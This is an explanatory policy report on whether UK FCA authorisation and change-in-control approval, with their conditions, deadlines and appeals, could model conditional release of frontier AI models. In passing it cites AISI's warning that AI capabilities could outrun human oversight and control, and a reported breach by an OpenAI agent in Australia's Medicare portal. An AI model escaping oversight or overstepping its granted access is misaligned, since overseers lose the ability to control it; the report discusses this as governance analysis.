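# FCA authorisation and change-in-control approval as models for the conditional release of frontier AI

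## Permission in advance, in finance and for frontier AI

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms in the United Kingdom treat their customers and behave in markets. Much of its power comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (FSMA), which makes certain acts unlawful until a regulator has approved them. Someone who wants to give investment advice for a living, or to buy a large stake in an insurance broker, must get approval first. The regulator can grant it, refuse it, or grant it with conditions.

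Under UK law, a company needs no permission to launch a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several people now want governments to be able to stop a launch. The FCA has long experience of granting approval with conditions, and is a possible model for a power to allow launches on conditions as well as to stop them.

### The FCA and its gateways

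The FCA opened in April 2013, after Parliament broke up its predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, in response to the banking crisis of 2008. It raises its budget from fees on the firms it regulates and answers to the Treasury and Parliament, but it is not a government department.

The FCA shares the work with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. The PRA supervises the soundness of banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms, which mostly means checking that they hold enough capital and ready money to survive bad years. The FCA supervises how those firms treat people. For nearly all other financial firms (financial advisers, most asset managers, brokers, consumer lenders), the FCA does both jobs. A new bank therefore applies to the PRA, which can approve it only if the FCA consents, while a new advice firm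 applies to the FCA alone.

A gateway is a legal rule that forbids an act until a regulator permits it. Most law instead leaves people free to act, then punishes them or makes them pay compensation if they cause harm. Road traffic law does both. Nobody may drive alone without a licence, however well they drive, and a licensed driver who drives dangerously still commits an offence.

Punishing harm afterwards puts less burden on people who were never going to cause any, and it lets a court judge what happened instead of what might. But it depends on somebody noticing the harm, tracing it to whoever caused it, and finding that person still around and able to pay. In finance, all three conditions often fail. A customer who buys an unsuitable pension may not find out for twenty years, by which time the adviser has retired or gone bust. So the law requires approval in advance, even though honest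 applicants have to wait and the regulator has to decide on plans and forecasts, some of which will turn out wrong. This approval supplements punishment, since the FCA can still fine a firm later.

Three of the FCA's gateways matter for the comparison with AI:

- Authorisation controls a business. A firm needs permission under Part 4A of FSMA before it carries on regulated activities, which are the financial services that the law lists, such as advising on investments or arranging insurance.
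- Change in control is about a transaction: a person who wants to acquire a significant holding in an authorised firm, or to increase one, needs approval before the deal goes through.
- Approver permission covers the approval of someone else's advertisement. With some exemptions, an authorised firm needs it before it can approve financial promotions (invitations to invest, borrow and so on) that unauthorised persons will issue.

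### How a model reaches its users

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it. Developers release models in different ways, and the method they choose determines how much control anyone has over the model afterwards.

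With hosted access, the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface that connects other companies' software to the model. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, close an account, tighten the safeguards overnight or withdraw the model.

In staged access, the developer starts with a small group, watches what happens, and then lets more people in. Developers usually host the models they release in stages, but they do not have to. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four successively larger versions between February and November 2019, so that outsiders could study the smaller ones first.

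The third way is to publish the weights. An open-weight model has public trained parameters, so anyone can copy, run and alter it. Customers like these models because they can run them on their own infrastructure, adapt them to specialised tasks and pay less, as Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* explains. But the developer gives up nearly all the control that hosting provides. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. Some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely, according to evidence that the Society for Computers & Law summarised in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

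"Open-weight" describes how a developer distributes a model and "frontier" describes how capable it is, so a model can be both, although journalists sometimes use the terms as opposites. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 Mozilla estimate that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. If that is roughly right, a rule that covered only hosted models would leave out open-weight systems about as capable as the hosted ones it had covered that spring.

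A regulator that allows a hosted model onto the market can later reverse its decision, because the developer can still carry out an order, but once an open-weight model is published, no later decision can reach every copy.

### Two kinds of power over a launch

A binary hold is a power either to allow a model's launch or to block it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something of this kind for the United States on 30 November 2026. His outline for legislation includes independent safety testing and authority for the government to block models it judges unsafe, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The outline also includes measures that are not binary, such as a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor. The US government had already caused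 two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

A binary hold allows only a crude decision, however thorough the testing behind it. Suppose testers find that a model is safe for almost every purpose but unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The official who receives this detailed finding can still only release the model to everyone or to nobody.

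Conditional release is permission to launch a model subject to binding terms on access, safeguards, monitoring or duration. For example, a regulator might let a developer offer a model for six months from its own servers, only to security teams whose identity it has checked. The developer would have to report serious misuse within a day and keep the weights private. After six months, it would have to come back to the regulator with evidence.

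Conditional release differs from staged access because its terms are binding. A developer that opens a model to a few trusted customers first may choose terms very like the ones above, but it can also drop them, perhaps when a competitor launches something better. Under conditional release, the developer would need the regulator's agreement to do so.

A regulator that can attach conditions can normally refuse as well, as the FCA can, so conditional release need not be more lenient than a binary hold. The disagreement is over whether the regulator should have an option between approval and refusal.

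### The UK position in December 2026

At present no UK body can give any of these answers. The organisation that comes closest is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, founded in 2023, that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It describes itself, on the page that carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), as a research organisation within a government department. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee admires its work and is blunt about its position: AISI is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release, nor disclosure of incidents, nor any action when AISI's view of a model's safety differs from the company's. The committee's list of gaps in the UK framework includes the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. (It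 wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, to have that power.)

It became clear in the autumn how much AISI's access depends on others. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing American frontier models. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. So AISI needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the tolerance of the developer's home government. A British statute could deal with the need for consent when a company wants to sell in Britain, but it is less obvious what it could do about the home government, given that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models.

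The UK has no statute on frontier AI. Many existing laws may apply to particular systems, and many regulators deal with some of the harms, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the result patchy and confused, with no single body to coordinate it. Nearly all of this law applies only once someone is using a system, and much of it only after harm has occurred. Like after-the-fact law in finance, it then depends on somebody noticing the harm. Neal Swaelens, who runs the company Manifold Security, complained to Infosecurity Magazine that breaches by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) keep coming to light months late, and gave the example of an OpenAI agent in the portal of Australia's Medicare system.

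On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a measure for learning how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith is right, the government could insist on tests that AISI now has to request. But a power to test a model would not let the government decide whether it launches, and the bill had not become law by the end of November.

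On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the other select committees, that humans must remain in control of AI. He read from a letter that AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had sent him the day before. They stressed how uncertain they were, but believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. Reuters, in *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, quoted another passage, in which they wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems.

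Burnham proposed four guardrails for international agreement, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI is a force for good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

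The last of these is the most relevant to release. Byrne (2026), the MP who questioned the Prime Minister, published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In it, Burnham added that developers should concentrate on getting their models to good actors and keeping them from bad ones. This amounts to a condition on access, but without the legal form. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, and they can decline both.

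Byrne, who also chairs the Commons committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, asked Burnham whether the companies would go along with the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed. Even if that is so, the exchange shows that much still depends on the companies' goodwill.

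The domestic measures he announced were administrative: a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by him, and an urgent look at the government's own cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The Prime Minister's Office also pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Its account of the day includes no frontier AI bill. The main effort is to go into a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. News coverage later that week, such as The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, was about this international push, and in early December there was still no new statute.

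Ministers have not ruled out requiring permission before a frontier model is launched. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". If Parliament decides to require permission, it will also have to decide what rulings a regulator may make on an application. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to copy the FCA's gateways for this purpose, so the comparison is an inference from how the gateways work and how well they have performed. The question is whether permission with conditions would suit the release of frontier AI in the UK better than a power only to allow or block a launch.

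## How a firm gets FCA authorisation

Part 4A of FSMA sets out how a firm gets permission to carry on regulated activities. Firms apply because section 19 forbids anyone to carry on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom, or purport to do so, unless they are authorised or exempt. This rule is known in the Act as the general prohibition.

### The general prohibition

Secondary legislation lists the regulated activities, which generally count as regulated only when someone does them by way of business. A woman who tells her brother to buy a particular fund needs no permission, but she would need it to give the same advice to paying strangers every week.

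Breaking the general prohibition is a crime under section 23, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison and an unlimited fine. An accused person has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence.

The civil consequences, in section 26, may worry a business with many customers more than the risk of prosecution. The business cannot enforce agreements it made in breach of the prohibition, and its customers can recover what they paid, plus compensation for any loss, unless a court finds it just and equitable to let the agreement stand. Enforcement therefore does not depend entirely on prosecutors, because customers who want their money back also have a reason to raise the breach.

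The largest group of people exempt from authorisation are appointed representatives, who do regulated business on behalf of an authorised firm, their principal. The principal accepts responsibility for what they do. Ministers think this exemption is too loose. The Financial Services and Markets Bill, now before Parliament, would require a firm to get the FCA's permission before acting as a principal, and the FCA could later vary or withdraw that permission, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explained in *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27* (2026). The FCA would still not authorise each representative.

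### The application

Three former pension consultants want to set up Alder Advice, a hypothetical firm that would advise on investments. Only the FCA handles applications for this activity, so they apply to the FCA under section 55A.

Alder must state in its application which regulated activities it wants to carry on. The FCA decides what else it needs to see, which for a firm like this means a business plan, financial forecasts, details of the owners and an account of how the firm will follow the rules. Alder must also pay a fee. The people who will run Alder need the FCA's approval as individuals too, and those applications have a separate deadline. Until the FCA decides, it can ask for more information, and Alder can withdraw its application by written notice under section 55V, *Determination of applications*.

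Alder cannot give regulated advice while it waits. It may already be paying rent and salaries, and its founders may have left their old jobs, so a slow decision can cost the firm a lot of money even if the FCA approves it.

### The threshold conditions

The FCA cannot grant permission simply because an applicant seems decent. Under section 55B it must ensure that the firm will satisfy the threshold conditions in Schedule 6 to the Act, and will continue to satisfy them. A firm that the FCA regulates alone has to meet five:

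- Location of offices: a company formed under UK law must have its head office in the UK, and its registered office as well. This tests whether the firm really runs its business from the UK.
- Effective supervision: the FCA must be able to supervise the firm, given how complicated its business and products are, how it organises itself and what links it has with other companies. A firm could fail because it belongs to a group whose structure hides who makes the decisions.
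- Appropriate resources: the firm needs enough money for the business it plans, and enough competent people and working systems.
- Suitability: the firm must be fit and proper. The FCA looks at the honesty and competence of its managers, the people connected with it, its precautions against financial crime and whether it has been open with the FCA.
- Business model: the firm's strategy must be suitable for a regulated business. The FCA asks whether the firm can run soundly on the plan it has described, and whether the plan fits with the interests of its customers and the integrity of the financial system.

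Banks and insurers must also satisfy a set of conditions that the PRA applies.

Only the first of the five conditions is close to a plain matter of fact. For the others, the FCA has to judge how a firm will behave from documents the firm wrote about itself and what the FCA can learn about the people involved. Because the FCA must ensure that the conditions will be met, serious doubt counts against the applicant. Alder's application fails if its founders cannot show how the firm would survive a year with half the clients they forecast, even if the FCA finds no wrongdoing.

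A firm must also keep meeting the conditions after it is approved. If it stops meeting them, the regulator can use its own-initiative power to change, restrict or cancel the firm's permission without the firm's request.

### Limitations and requirements

Suppose the FCA concludes that Alder's founders know pension funds well but have never advised members of the public, and that the firm has no systems for keeping clients' money separate from its own. Part 4A gives the FCA two ways to approve Alder for only the work it can do well. Without them, the FCA would have to either reject a firm that is competent at most of what it wants to do or approve it for everything, including work it isn't ready for.

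A limitation is a limit written into the description of a permitted activity. Under section 55E, the FCA must specify which activities it is permitting and may include limitations, such as on the circumstances in which the firm may carry on an activity. For example, the FCA could permit Alder to give investment advice only to professional clients. The rules treat these clients, which include pension funds and large companies, as experienced enough to need less protection.

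A requirement is a separate order, attached to a firm's permission, to do or not do something. The FCA can impose one under section 55L, and the PRA can do so under section 55M. For example, the FCA could require Alder not to hold client money.

| | Limitation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Power the FCA uses | Section 55E | Section 55L |
| What it does | Narrows the activity that the firm has permission for | Orders the firm to act, or to refrain from acting |
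| Alder's version | Advice to professional clients only | No holding of client money |
| How Alder would break it | It advises a retired teacher on her savings | It takes a pension fund's £2 million into its own account, to invest later |

Alder's FCA permission does not cover advising people like the retired teacher, so Alder acts without permission when it advises her, even if the advice is excellent. The permission does cover advising the pension fund, but when Alder takes the fund's £2 million, it breaks an order about how it runs its business.

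Both breaches leave Alder open to a fine, public censure or worse. Neither is normally a crime, because Alder is now authorised and section 20 treats an authorised firm that goes beyond its permission as a regulatory offender, though some consumer credit business is an exception. The threat of prison is mostly for people who breach the general prohibition by doing regulated business without authorisation.

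Requirements can apply more widely than limitations. Under section 55N, a requirement may extend to unregulated activities, refer to the firm's relationship with the rest of its group, and expire after a set period. If Alder also sold accounting software, which needs no permission, the FCA could require it to stop lending money to the software business. A limitation could not do this because it only describes a regulated activity. The FCA could also require Alder to submit its accounts every month for the first year, after which the requirement would lapse.

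Alder can ask the FCA to change its restrictions as it grows. It would apply to vary its permission if it wanted to advise the public, and to vary or cancel the requirement if it wanted to hold client money. *Determination of applications* covers both applications, and the FCA could grant one and refuse the other.

Limitations and requirements are the part of the authorisation process closest to conditional release. By inference, a licence to offer a model only to vetted security teams would resemble a limitation, and an order to report serious misuse within a day would resemble a requirement.

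### Refusal and appeal

If the FCA wants to refuse an application, it must first send the applicant a warning notice under section 55X. The notice must give reasons and allow at least 14 days for a reply. If the FCA still wants to refuse after reading the reply, it sends a decision notice, which also gives reasons and tells the applicant of its right to take the matter to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court that hears challenges to public bodies' decisions. If the applicant does not do so within 28 days, the FCA issues a final notice and usually publishes it.

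The FCA must follow the same steps to give a firm less than it requested, for instance by adding a limitation the firm does not accept. Applicants often agree to the restriction and amend the application, which avoids the notices. Alder's founders might well prefer to get permission to serve professional clients this autumn rather than argue until next autumn about serving the general public.

The rules for senior managers have been more rigid, because the FCA has had to issue the notices even when granting a conditional or time-limited approval that the firm had requested. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Bill would remove this requirement where the regulator grants only what the firm asked for, but keep it where the regulator refuses or imposes different conditions.

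The Upper Tribunal looks at the case afresh and can consider evidence that the FCA never saw. It cannot authorise a firm itself. Under section 133, it either dismisses the challenge or sends the application back to the FCA, which must follow the Tribunal's findings on the facts and the law when it decides again. If the FCA refused Alder because it thought a founder had lied about an old debt, and the Tribunal finds that he told the truth, the FCA can no longer refuse on that ground. It could still refuse because the firm has too little capital.

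An applicant that learns the FCA intends to refuse its application can withdraw it before the FCA decides. The FCA then publishes no refusal, and the firm can return with a better application. Because of these withdrawals, the number of formal refusals understates how many firms the FCA keeps out.

### The clock

Under section 55V, the FCA must decide a complete application within six months of receiving the completed version. It may decide an incomplete application if it thinks that appropriate, and must do so within twelve months of receiving it. Where the PRA needs the FCA's consent, both must decide within the same period. For firms that want only to distribute insurance, the limit for a complete application is three months.

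Suppose Alder applies on 1 February and the FCA asks it questions. If Alder's answers complete the application on 1 May, the FCA has until 31 October to decide. If Alder never supplies the missing information, the FCA must decide by 31 January of the following year, using the information it has.

Alder gains nothing if the FCA misses the deadline. Under section 55V, the regulator "must" decide in time, but the section attaches no consequence to its failure. Alder has permission only if the regulator grants it, and the regulator has to confirm the grant in a written notice with a starting date. Part 4A does not provide for deemed approval, which is approval that arises by law when the regulator fails to decide in time. Alder could complain or ask the High Court to order the FCA to decide, but it would commit an offence if it started advising clients in the meantime.

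This protects the public from firms the FCA has not finished checking. But the applicant suffers when the FCA is slow, and the only pressure on the FCA to decide faster comes from courts, ministers and its own published figures.

It therefore matters a good deal who decides that an application is complete. In a City AM opinion piece, *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*, Salem and Borley (2026) accuse the FCA and the PRA of calling applications incomplete, fairly or not, to buy time. They add that the FCA sometimes treats an application as not received at all, on the ground that it lacks the minimum information. They accept that the backlogs of a few years ago have shrunk, but complain that applicants often do not know when the regulator will decide, or even when it will start.

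One FCA practice partly answers them. Since 2022 the FCA has published how many calendar days it takes to decide the fastest quarter, half and three-quarters of applications, counting from the date of receipt. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, described this practice in a letter to the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, published as *KPIs and metrics for authorisations processes* (2025). Calling an application incomplete doesn't improve these figures, though calling it "not received" presumably would, because the count would not have begun.

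### The shorter deadlines

The Treasury consulted on shorter limits between July and September 2025. The vast majority of respondents liked the idea, and the Treasury confirmed it on 12 May 2026, as Simmons & Simmons reported in *HM Treasury response to regulatory cross-cutting reforms consultation* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie sets out the old and new limits side by side, including these:

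| Type of application | Limit in force | Confirmed new limit |
|---|---|---|
| New firm, complete | 6 months | 4 months |
| New firm, incomplete | 12 months | 10 months |
| New insurance distribution business, complete | 3 months | 3 months |
| New insurance distribution business, incomplete | 12 months | 10 months |
| Change to a permission or a requirement, complete | 6 months | 4 months |
| Change to a permission or a requirement, incomplete | 12 months | 10 months |

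Under the new limits, the FCA would have to decide on Alder's application by 31 August if the firm completed it on 1 May, and by 30 November if the firm never completed it.

The new limits are not yet law. They are in clause 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which began in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows that the Bill had reached the Commons but had not received Royal Assent when the page was updated on 27 November. UK Parliament's list of papers shows that MPs' latest amendments were published the same day, with the Bill in committee. Even after Royal Assent, the limits may not apply immediately, because most of the Bill will take effect only on dates the Treasury chooses. Baker McKenzie advises firms to plan around the existing deadlines until the changes are final.

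The FCA already measures itself against the new deadlines of four and ten months, although it is still legally bound only by the limits of six and twelve months. It promised in July 2025 to do this from the start of 2026. Simmons & Simmons report that it published the first results in February and that the PRA followed in March.

The FCA has also accepted some voluntary targets. According to the FCA, an authorised firm that wants to add activities close to its existing business should get an answer within three months if its application is complete and six if it is not. One reservation in the letter to Reeves would matter to any new sector. If Parliament brings firms with no experience of regulation into the FCA's remit, the FCA will report on their applications separately for at least 12 months. It evidently expects these applications to take longer than those from firms it knows.

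The FCA agreed to the shorter limits but was wary of them. In the letter, Rathi wrote that applicants can benefit from extra time to fix problems or finish raising capital, and that without it the FCA might start more refusal proceedings. The authorisation process supports his argument, although the FCA had an interest in making it because it would have to work faster. The FCA cannot approve a firm that fails the threshold conditions, and it needs weeks to send a warning notice and consider the reply. As the deadline for an incomplete application approaches, it has to refuse the application or hope that the firm withdraws. The FCA later said that the chosen targets leave firms some time to respond to feedback, which reduces the risk of more refusals but does not remove it.

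Some peers proposed stricter rules in UK Parliament's *Fourth Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). Baroness Neville-Rolfe and Lord Altrincham wanted the Treasury's new power to change the limits without another Act to be restricted to reductions. Lord Holmes of Richmond proposed that the Treasury would have to cut any limit the regulators had met for two years running, which would give regulators a reason not to meet their limits consistently. To address Salem and Borley's suspicion, Lord Hunt of Wirral proposed requiring the regulators to report, so far as reasonably practicable, how often and for how long they pause or extend a statutory period.

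### "Minded to approve"

New firms often struggle to raise money because investors do not want to fund a business that may never open, yet the FCA cannot authorise a business that has no money. The FCA can help by telling an applicant that it is "minded to approve", meaning it intends to grant permission once the firm has dealt with specified outstanding matters. For Alder, the FCA might say that it is satisfied with the people and the plan and will grant permission when the promised capital is in the bank. The founders can show that statement to their investors.

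A "minded to approve" decision indicates what the FCA will do, but does not permit anything. The general prohibition still applies to Alder, the application remains undecided, and nothing in section 55V pauses the deadline for deciding it while the founders collect the money. The FCA can change its mind if it learns something new, such as that the money comes from a fraudster.

Requirements and "minded to approve" lists both let the FCA avoid refusing a firm that is nearly good enough. Alder can trade while it obeys a requirement, but it has to finish everything on a "minded to approve" list before it can advise its first client. The Bill's provisional licences would add a third route, letting some early-stage firms do limited business for up to two years.

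### What the gateway judges

All five threshold conditions are about the firm: where it is, whether the FCA can supervise it, what resources it has, who runs it and how it plans to make money. The FCA gives permission for a kind of business, but it also looks at products when deciding, because it cannot assess a lender's business model without knowing roughly what loans the lender will offer.

Once Alder has permission to advise professional clients on investments, it does not have to ask the FCA before recommending a bond that did not exist when it applied. A consumer lender can usually redesign its loans without applying again. Separately from authorisation, other rules govern how firms design and sell products, and the FCA can ban harmful products. In a few areas, however, the law requires approval for each product. For example, a fund manager that wants to offer certain funds to the general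 public needs the FCA to authorise the fund as well as the manager.

A firm has to apply to the FCA again when it wants to do a different kind of regulated business. The FCA's quicker voluntary targets cover only new activities that fit the firm's existing business model. Rathi explains in his letter that a change that does not fit is more like an application from a new firm, so the FCA wants up to four months for a complete application and ten for an incomplete one.

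By inference, an AI regime that copied only authorisation would assess a developer once, for the business of offering frontier models. The developer could then launch each new model without further approval, as Alder can recommend each new bond, even if the model was far more capable than any the regulator had seen when it gave permission.

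## How the FCA approves a change of control

Suppose that two years after Alder Advice opens, its founders want to sell 60% of it to Birch Holdings, a hypothetical UK company with no financial permission of its own. The FCA assessed Alder when three former pension consultants owned and ran it. Birch could replace them, load the firm with debt or push its advisers to recommend whatever pays the highest fees. If nobody checked buyers, a fraudster who could not get a new firm authorised could buy one that already was.

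Under Part XII of FSMA, *Control Over Authorised Persons*, the buyer must get approval before the purchase. This approval covers only that purchase, whereas authorisation lets a firm carry on a kind of business for as long as it keeps to the rules. If Birch buys Alder this year and another advice firm next year, it needs approval both times. One respondent to a consultation wanted the PRA and FCA to offer time-limited approvals to people they had already approved as controllers, the Act's word for owners with a significant holding. The regulators refused because they want to judge each notification on its own merits, according to their *Prudential assessment of acquisitions and increases in control* (2024).

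Permission to launch a particular AI model would presumably resemble change-in-control approval more than authorisation, because the regulator would review each launch, even when it knew the developer well.

### Who has to give notice

A person who decides to acquire or increase control over an authorised firm must give the regulator written notice, known as a section 178 notice, before doing so. The notice goes to the PRA if the PRA authorises the firm, and otherwise to the FCA. As the buyer, Birch must send this notice, and Alder must separately tell the FCA that its ownership is changing.

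Under section 181, a person acquires control by holding 10% or more of the shares or votes in the firm or its parent company. A smaller holding also counts if it gives the holder significant influence over the firm's management. The buyer needs fresh approval each time its holding reaches 20%, 30% or 50%, or when it becomes the firm's parent. An investor in a bank can therefore go from 12% to 19% without new approval, but needs it to go from 19% to 21%.

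The first threshold is higher for some firms. Mondaq's *UK Change In Control Regime* puts it at 20% for general insurance intermediaries, most consumer credit firms and home finance firms, and at 33% for consumer credit firms with a limited permission. Birch's 60% would cross both.

The rules also cover several ways of gaining influence without buying a large block of shares:

- Influence through rights: someone with 5% of the shares may be a controller if they can appoint a director or veto changes to the business plan.
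- Acting together: if one shareholder with 9% of the votes agrees with another, who has 2%, that the second will not vote, the FCA counts both as controlling 11%.
- Owning the owner: a woman who owns 70% of Birch would become a controller of Alder too, and would need approval herself.

The first two examples follow the FCA's 2024 guidance, *Prudential Assessment of Acquisitions and Increases in Control* (FG24/5). It replaced the European guidelines that the UK regulators had kept using after Brexit.

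A person can cross a threshold by accident. If a firm buys back shares from its other investors, someone who held 9.5% may end up with 10.2%. The FCA accepts that section 178 probably does not apply to people who became controllers without knowing it, but expects them to report the change as soon as they find out. Sellers have to give notice when their holdings fall below a threshold, but don't need approval.

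### What the FCA judges

The FCA must consider whether Birch is a suitable owner and whether the purchase is financially sound, to ensure that Alder will have sound and prudent management. It must take account of how much influence Birch will have. It must disregard the economic needs of the market, so it cannot turn Birch down on the grounds that Britain already has plenty of advice firms.

Section 186 lists six matters on which the FCA can base an objection:

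- The buyer's reputation. The FCA looks at Birch's honesty and competence, including any convictions, investigations and past dealings with regulators.
- The people who will run the firm. If Birch plans to bring in a new chief executive, the FCA considers that person's reputation, knowledge, skills and experience.
- The buyer's finances. Birch must be able to pay for the deal and support Alder afterwards, and the FCA usually looks three years ahead. Birch may borrow the money, but the FCA will want to know how it plans to repay the loan and whether it will drain Alder to do so.
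- The firm's own compliance. Alder must still be able to meet the threshold conditions and any rules on capital after the sale.
- The new group. If Alder joins a group of companies, the FCA has to be able to supervise it there, share information with other regulators and settle which of them is responsible for what.
- Financial crime. The FCA considers whether there are reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing in connection with the deal, or an increased risk of either. One of the things it checks is whether the buyer has valued the firm far above its market price.

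The FCA examines some buyers more closely than others. A fund manager taking less than 20% can usually sign a declaration instead of answering a full set of questions. The FCA may ask for more information from a buyer that plans to change the firm's strategy or expand it quickly. It expects anyone buying 50% or more to provide a business plan covering at least three years.

The FCA can object only if it has reasonable grounds under one of these six headings, or if the buyer's information is incomplete. This favours the applicant more than authorisation does, because doubt about Birch must amount to reasonable grounds before the FCA can stop the sale. The FCA accepts that a buyer is of good repute if there is no reliable evidence to the contrary and no reasonable ground for doubt, but it says a clean criminal record may not be enough to show integrity.

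### Approve, approve with conditions, or object

Section 185 gives the FCA three choices. It can approve the purchase unconditionally, propose to approve it with conditions, or propose to object.

The last two are only proposals at first because the FCA must issue the same warning and decision notices as when it refuses authorisation. Birch has the same right to go to the Upper Tribunal. Here too, a buyer facing rejection can withdraw before the FCA rejects it, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *New power for UK regulators over change of control in financial services* (2023).

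Conditions under section 187 bind the buyer, unlike Part 4A requirements, which bind the authorised firm. The FCA might, for example, approve Birch on condition that it keeps £500,000 available to support Alder, or that one of its directors stays off Alder's board. The FCA can later vary or cancel a condition. A condition cannot require the buyer to acquire a particular level of holding, so the FCA cannot tell Birch to buy 49% instead of 60%. Osborne Clarke sees few other limits on what the conditions can contain.

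The conditions in the warning notice take effect immediately as interim conditions. Birch may complete the purchase while it disputes them, provided it complies with them. If the FCA has instead proposed to object, Birch has to wait to complete the purchase.

When the target is a bank or insurer, the PRA decides but must consult the FCA, which can direct the PRA to object or impose conditions if there are reasonable grounds for concern about financial crime. The FCA must consult the PRA on some of the cases it decides itself. The PRA can then require the FCA to impose conditions connected with the firm's soundness or supervision, but cannot require it to object.

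### How the test for conditions changed

As the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* stood in January 2018, a regulator could impose conditions only if it would otherwise propose to object, or if the other regulator had directed it to. Without such a direction, it therefore needed enough evidence to refuse before it could impose conditions instead.

The old test left a gap. Suppose another regulator is investigating one of Birch's directors for misleading investors at his last company. He denies it, and nobody will know the result for a year. If the FCA is worried but does not yet have reasonable grounds to object, it must approve the purchase unconditionally.

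Parliament widened the test after the collapse of Greensill Capital, a company that lent to businesses. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had called for urgent reform to stop existing banks from passing to owners who would never have obtained a banking licence themselves. Since 29 August 2023, a regulator has also been able to impose conditions if doing so appears desirable to advance any of its objectives. The FCA's objectives include protecting consumers and the integrity of the financial system, promoting competition and, since 2023, helping the UK economy to grow and compete internationally.

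| What the FCA finds | Under the old test | Under the current test |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds to object, which conditions would remove | It can approve with conditions | It can approve with conditions |
| Real concerns, but no grounds to object | It must approve unconditionally | It can approve with conditions if they would advance an objective |
| No concerns | It must approve unconditionally | It will normally approve unconditionally |

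The FCA can now attach conditions to a purchase that it has no power to stop. The test for doing so is fairly easy to meet, because the conditions only have to appear desirable to the regulator.

The FCA says little in its guidance about how it will use this freedom. In the two-sentence chapter on the subject, it restates the power and gives one example of when it might use it: unresolved matters, such as outstanding proceedings against the buyer. Elsewhere, the FCA says that it may deal with allegations and pending investigations by imposing conditions, but that some buyers may prefer to consider whether this is the right time for the deal. Osborne Clarke had given a similar example a year earlier, in which the regulator imposes conditions relating to the outcome of an investigation.

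These examples all concern a buyer who is waiting for someone else's decision, but the statutory test is much wider and could cover a buyer with a clean record whose plans worry the FCA for some other reason. A buyer cannot tell from the guidance how far beyond the examples the FCA would go. In Osborne Clarke's experience, regulators had used their old power sparingly, and the firm thought the new one might lead to more conditional approvals.

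The 2023 change seems useful for thinking about AI because testers may find worrying signs in a model without being able to show that it is dangerous. If a regulator could only allow or block a launch, and needed solid grounds to block it, it would have to let such a model launch on whatever terms the developer chose. A rule like the current section 187 would let the regulator take less drastic action on weaker evidence.

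### The 60 working days

The FCA must acknowledge a complete section 178 notice in writing by the end of the second working day after it arrives. The assessment period then lasts for 60 working days, starting with the day of the acknowledgement. Weekends and bank holidays in England and Wales do not count. Birch's purchase might go like this:

| Date | What happens | Day of the assessment period |
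|---|---|---|
| Thursday 3 June 2027 | Birch's complete notice reaches the FCA before 4 pm | Not yet started |
| Monday 7 June | The FCA acknowledges the notice | 1 |
| Monday 5 July | The FCA asks to see Birch's loan agreements | Interrupted after day 20 |
| Monday 19 July | The FCA receives them | 21 |
| Tuesday 7 September | The FCA approves the purchase | 56 |
| Monday 13 September | Last day for the FCA to act | 60 |
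| Wednesday 6 September 2028 | Last day for Birch to complete the purchase | Long over |

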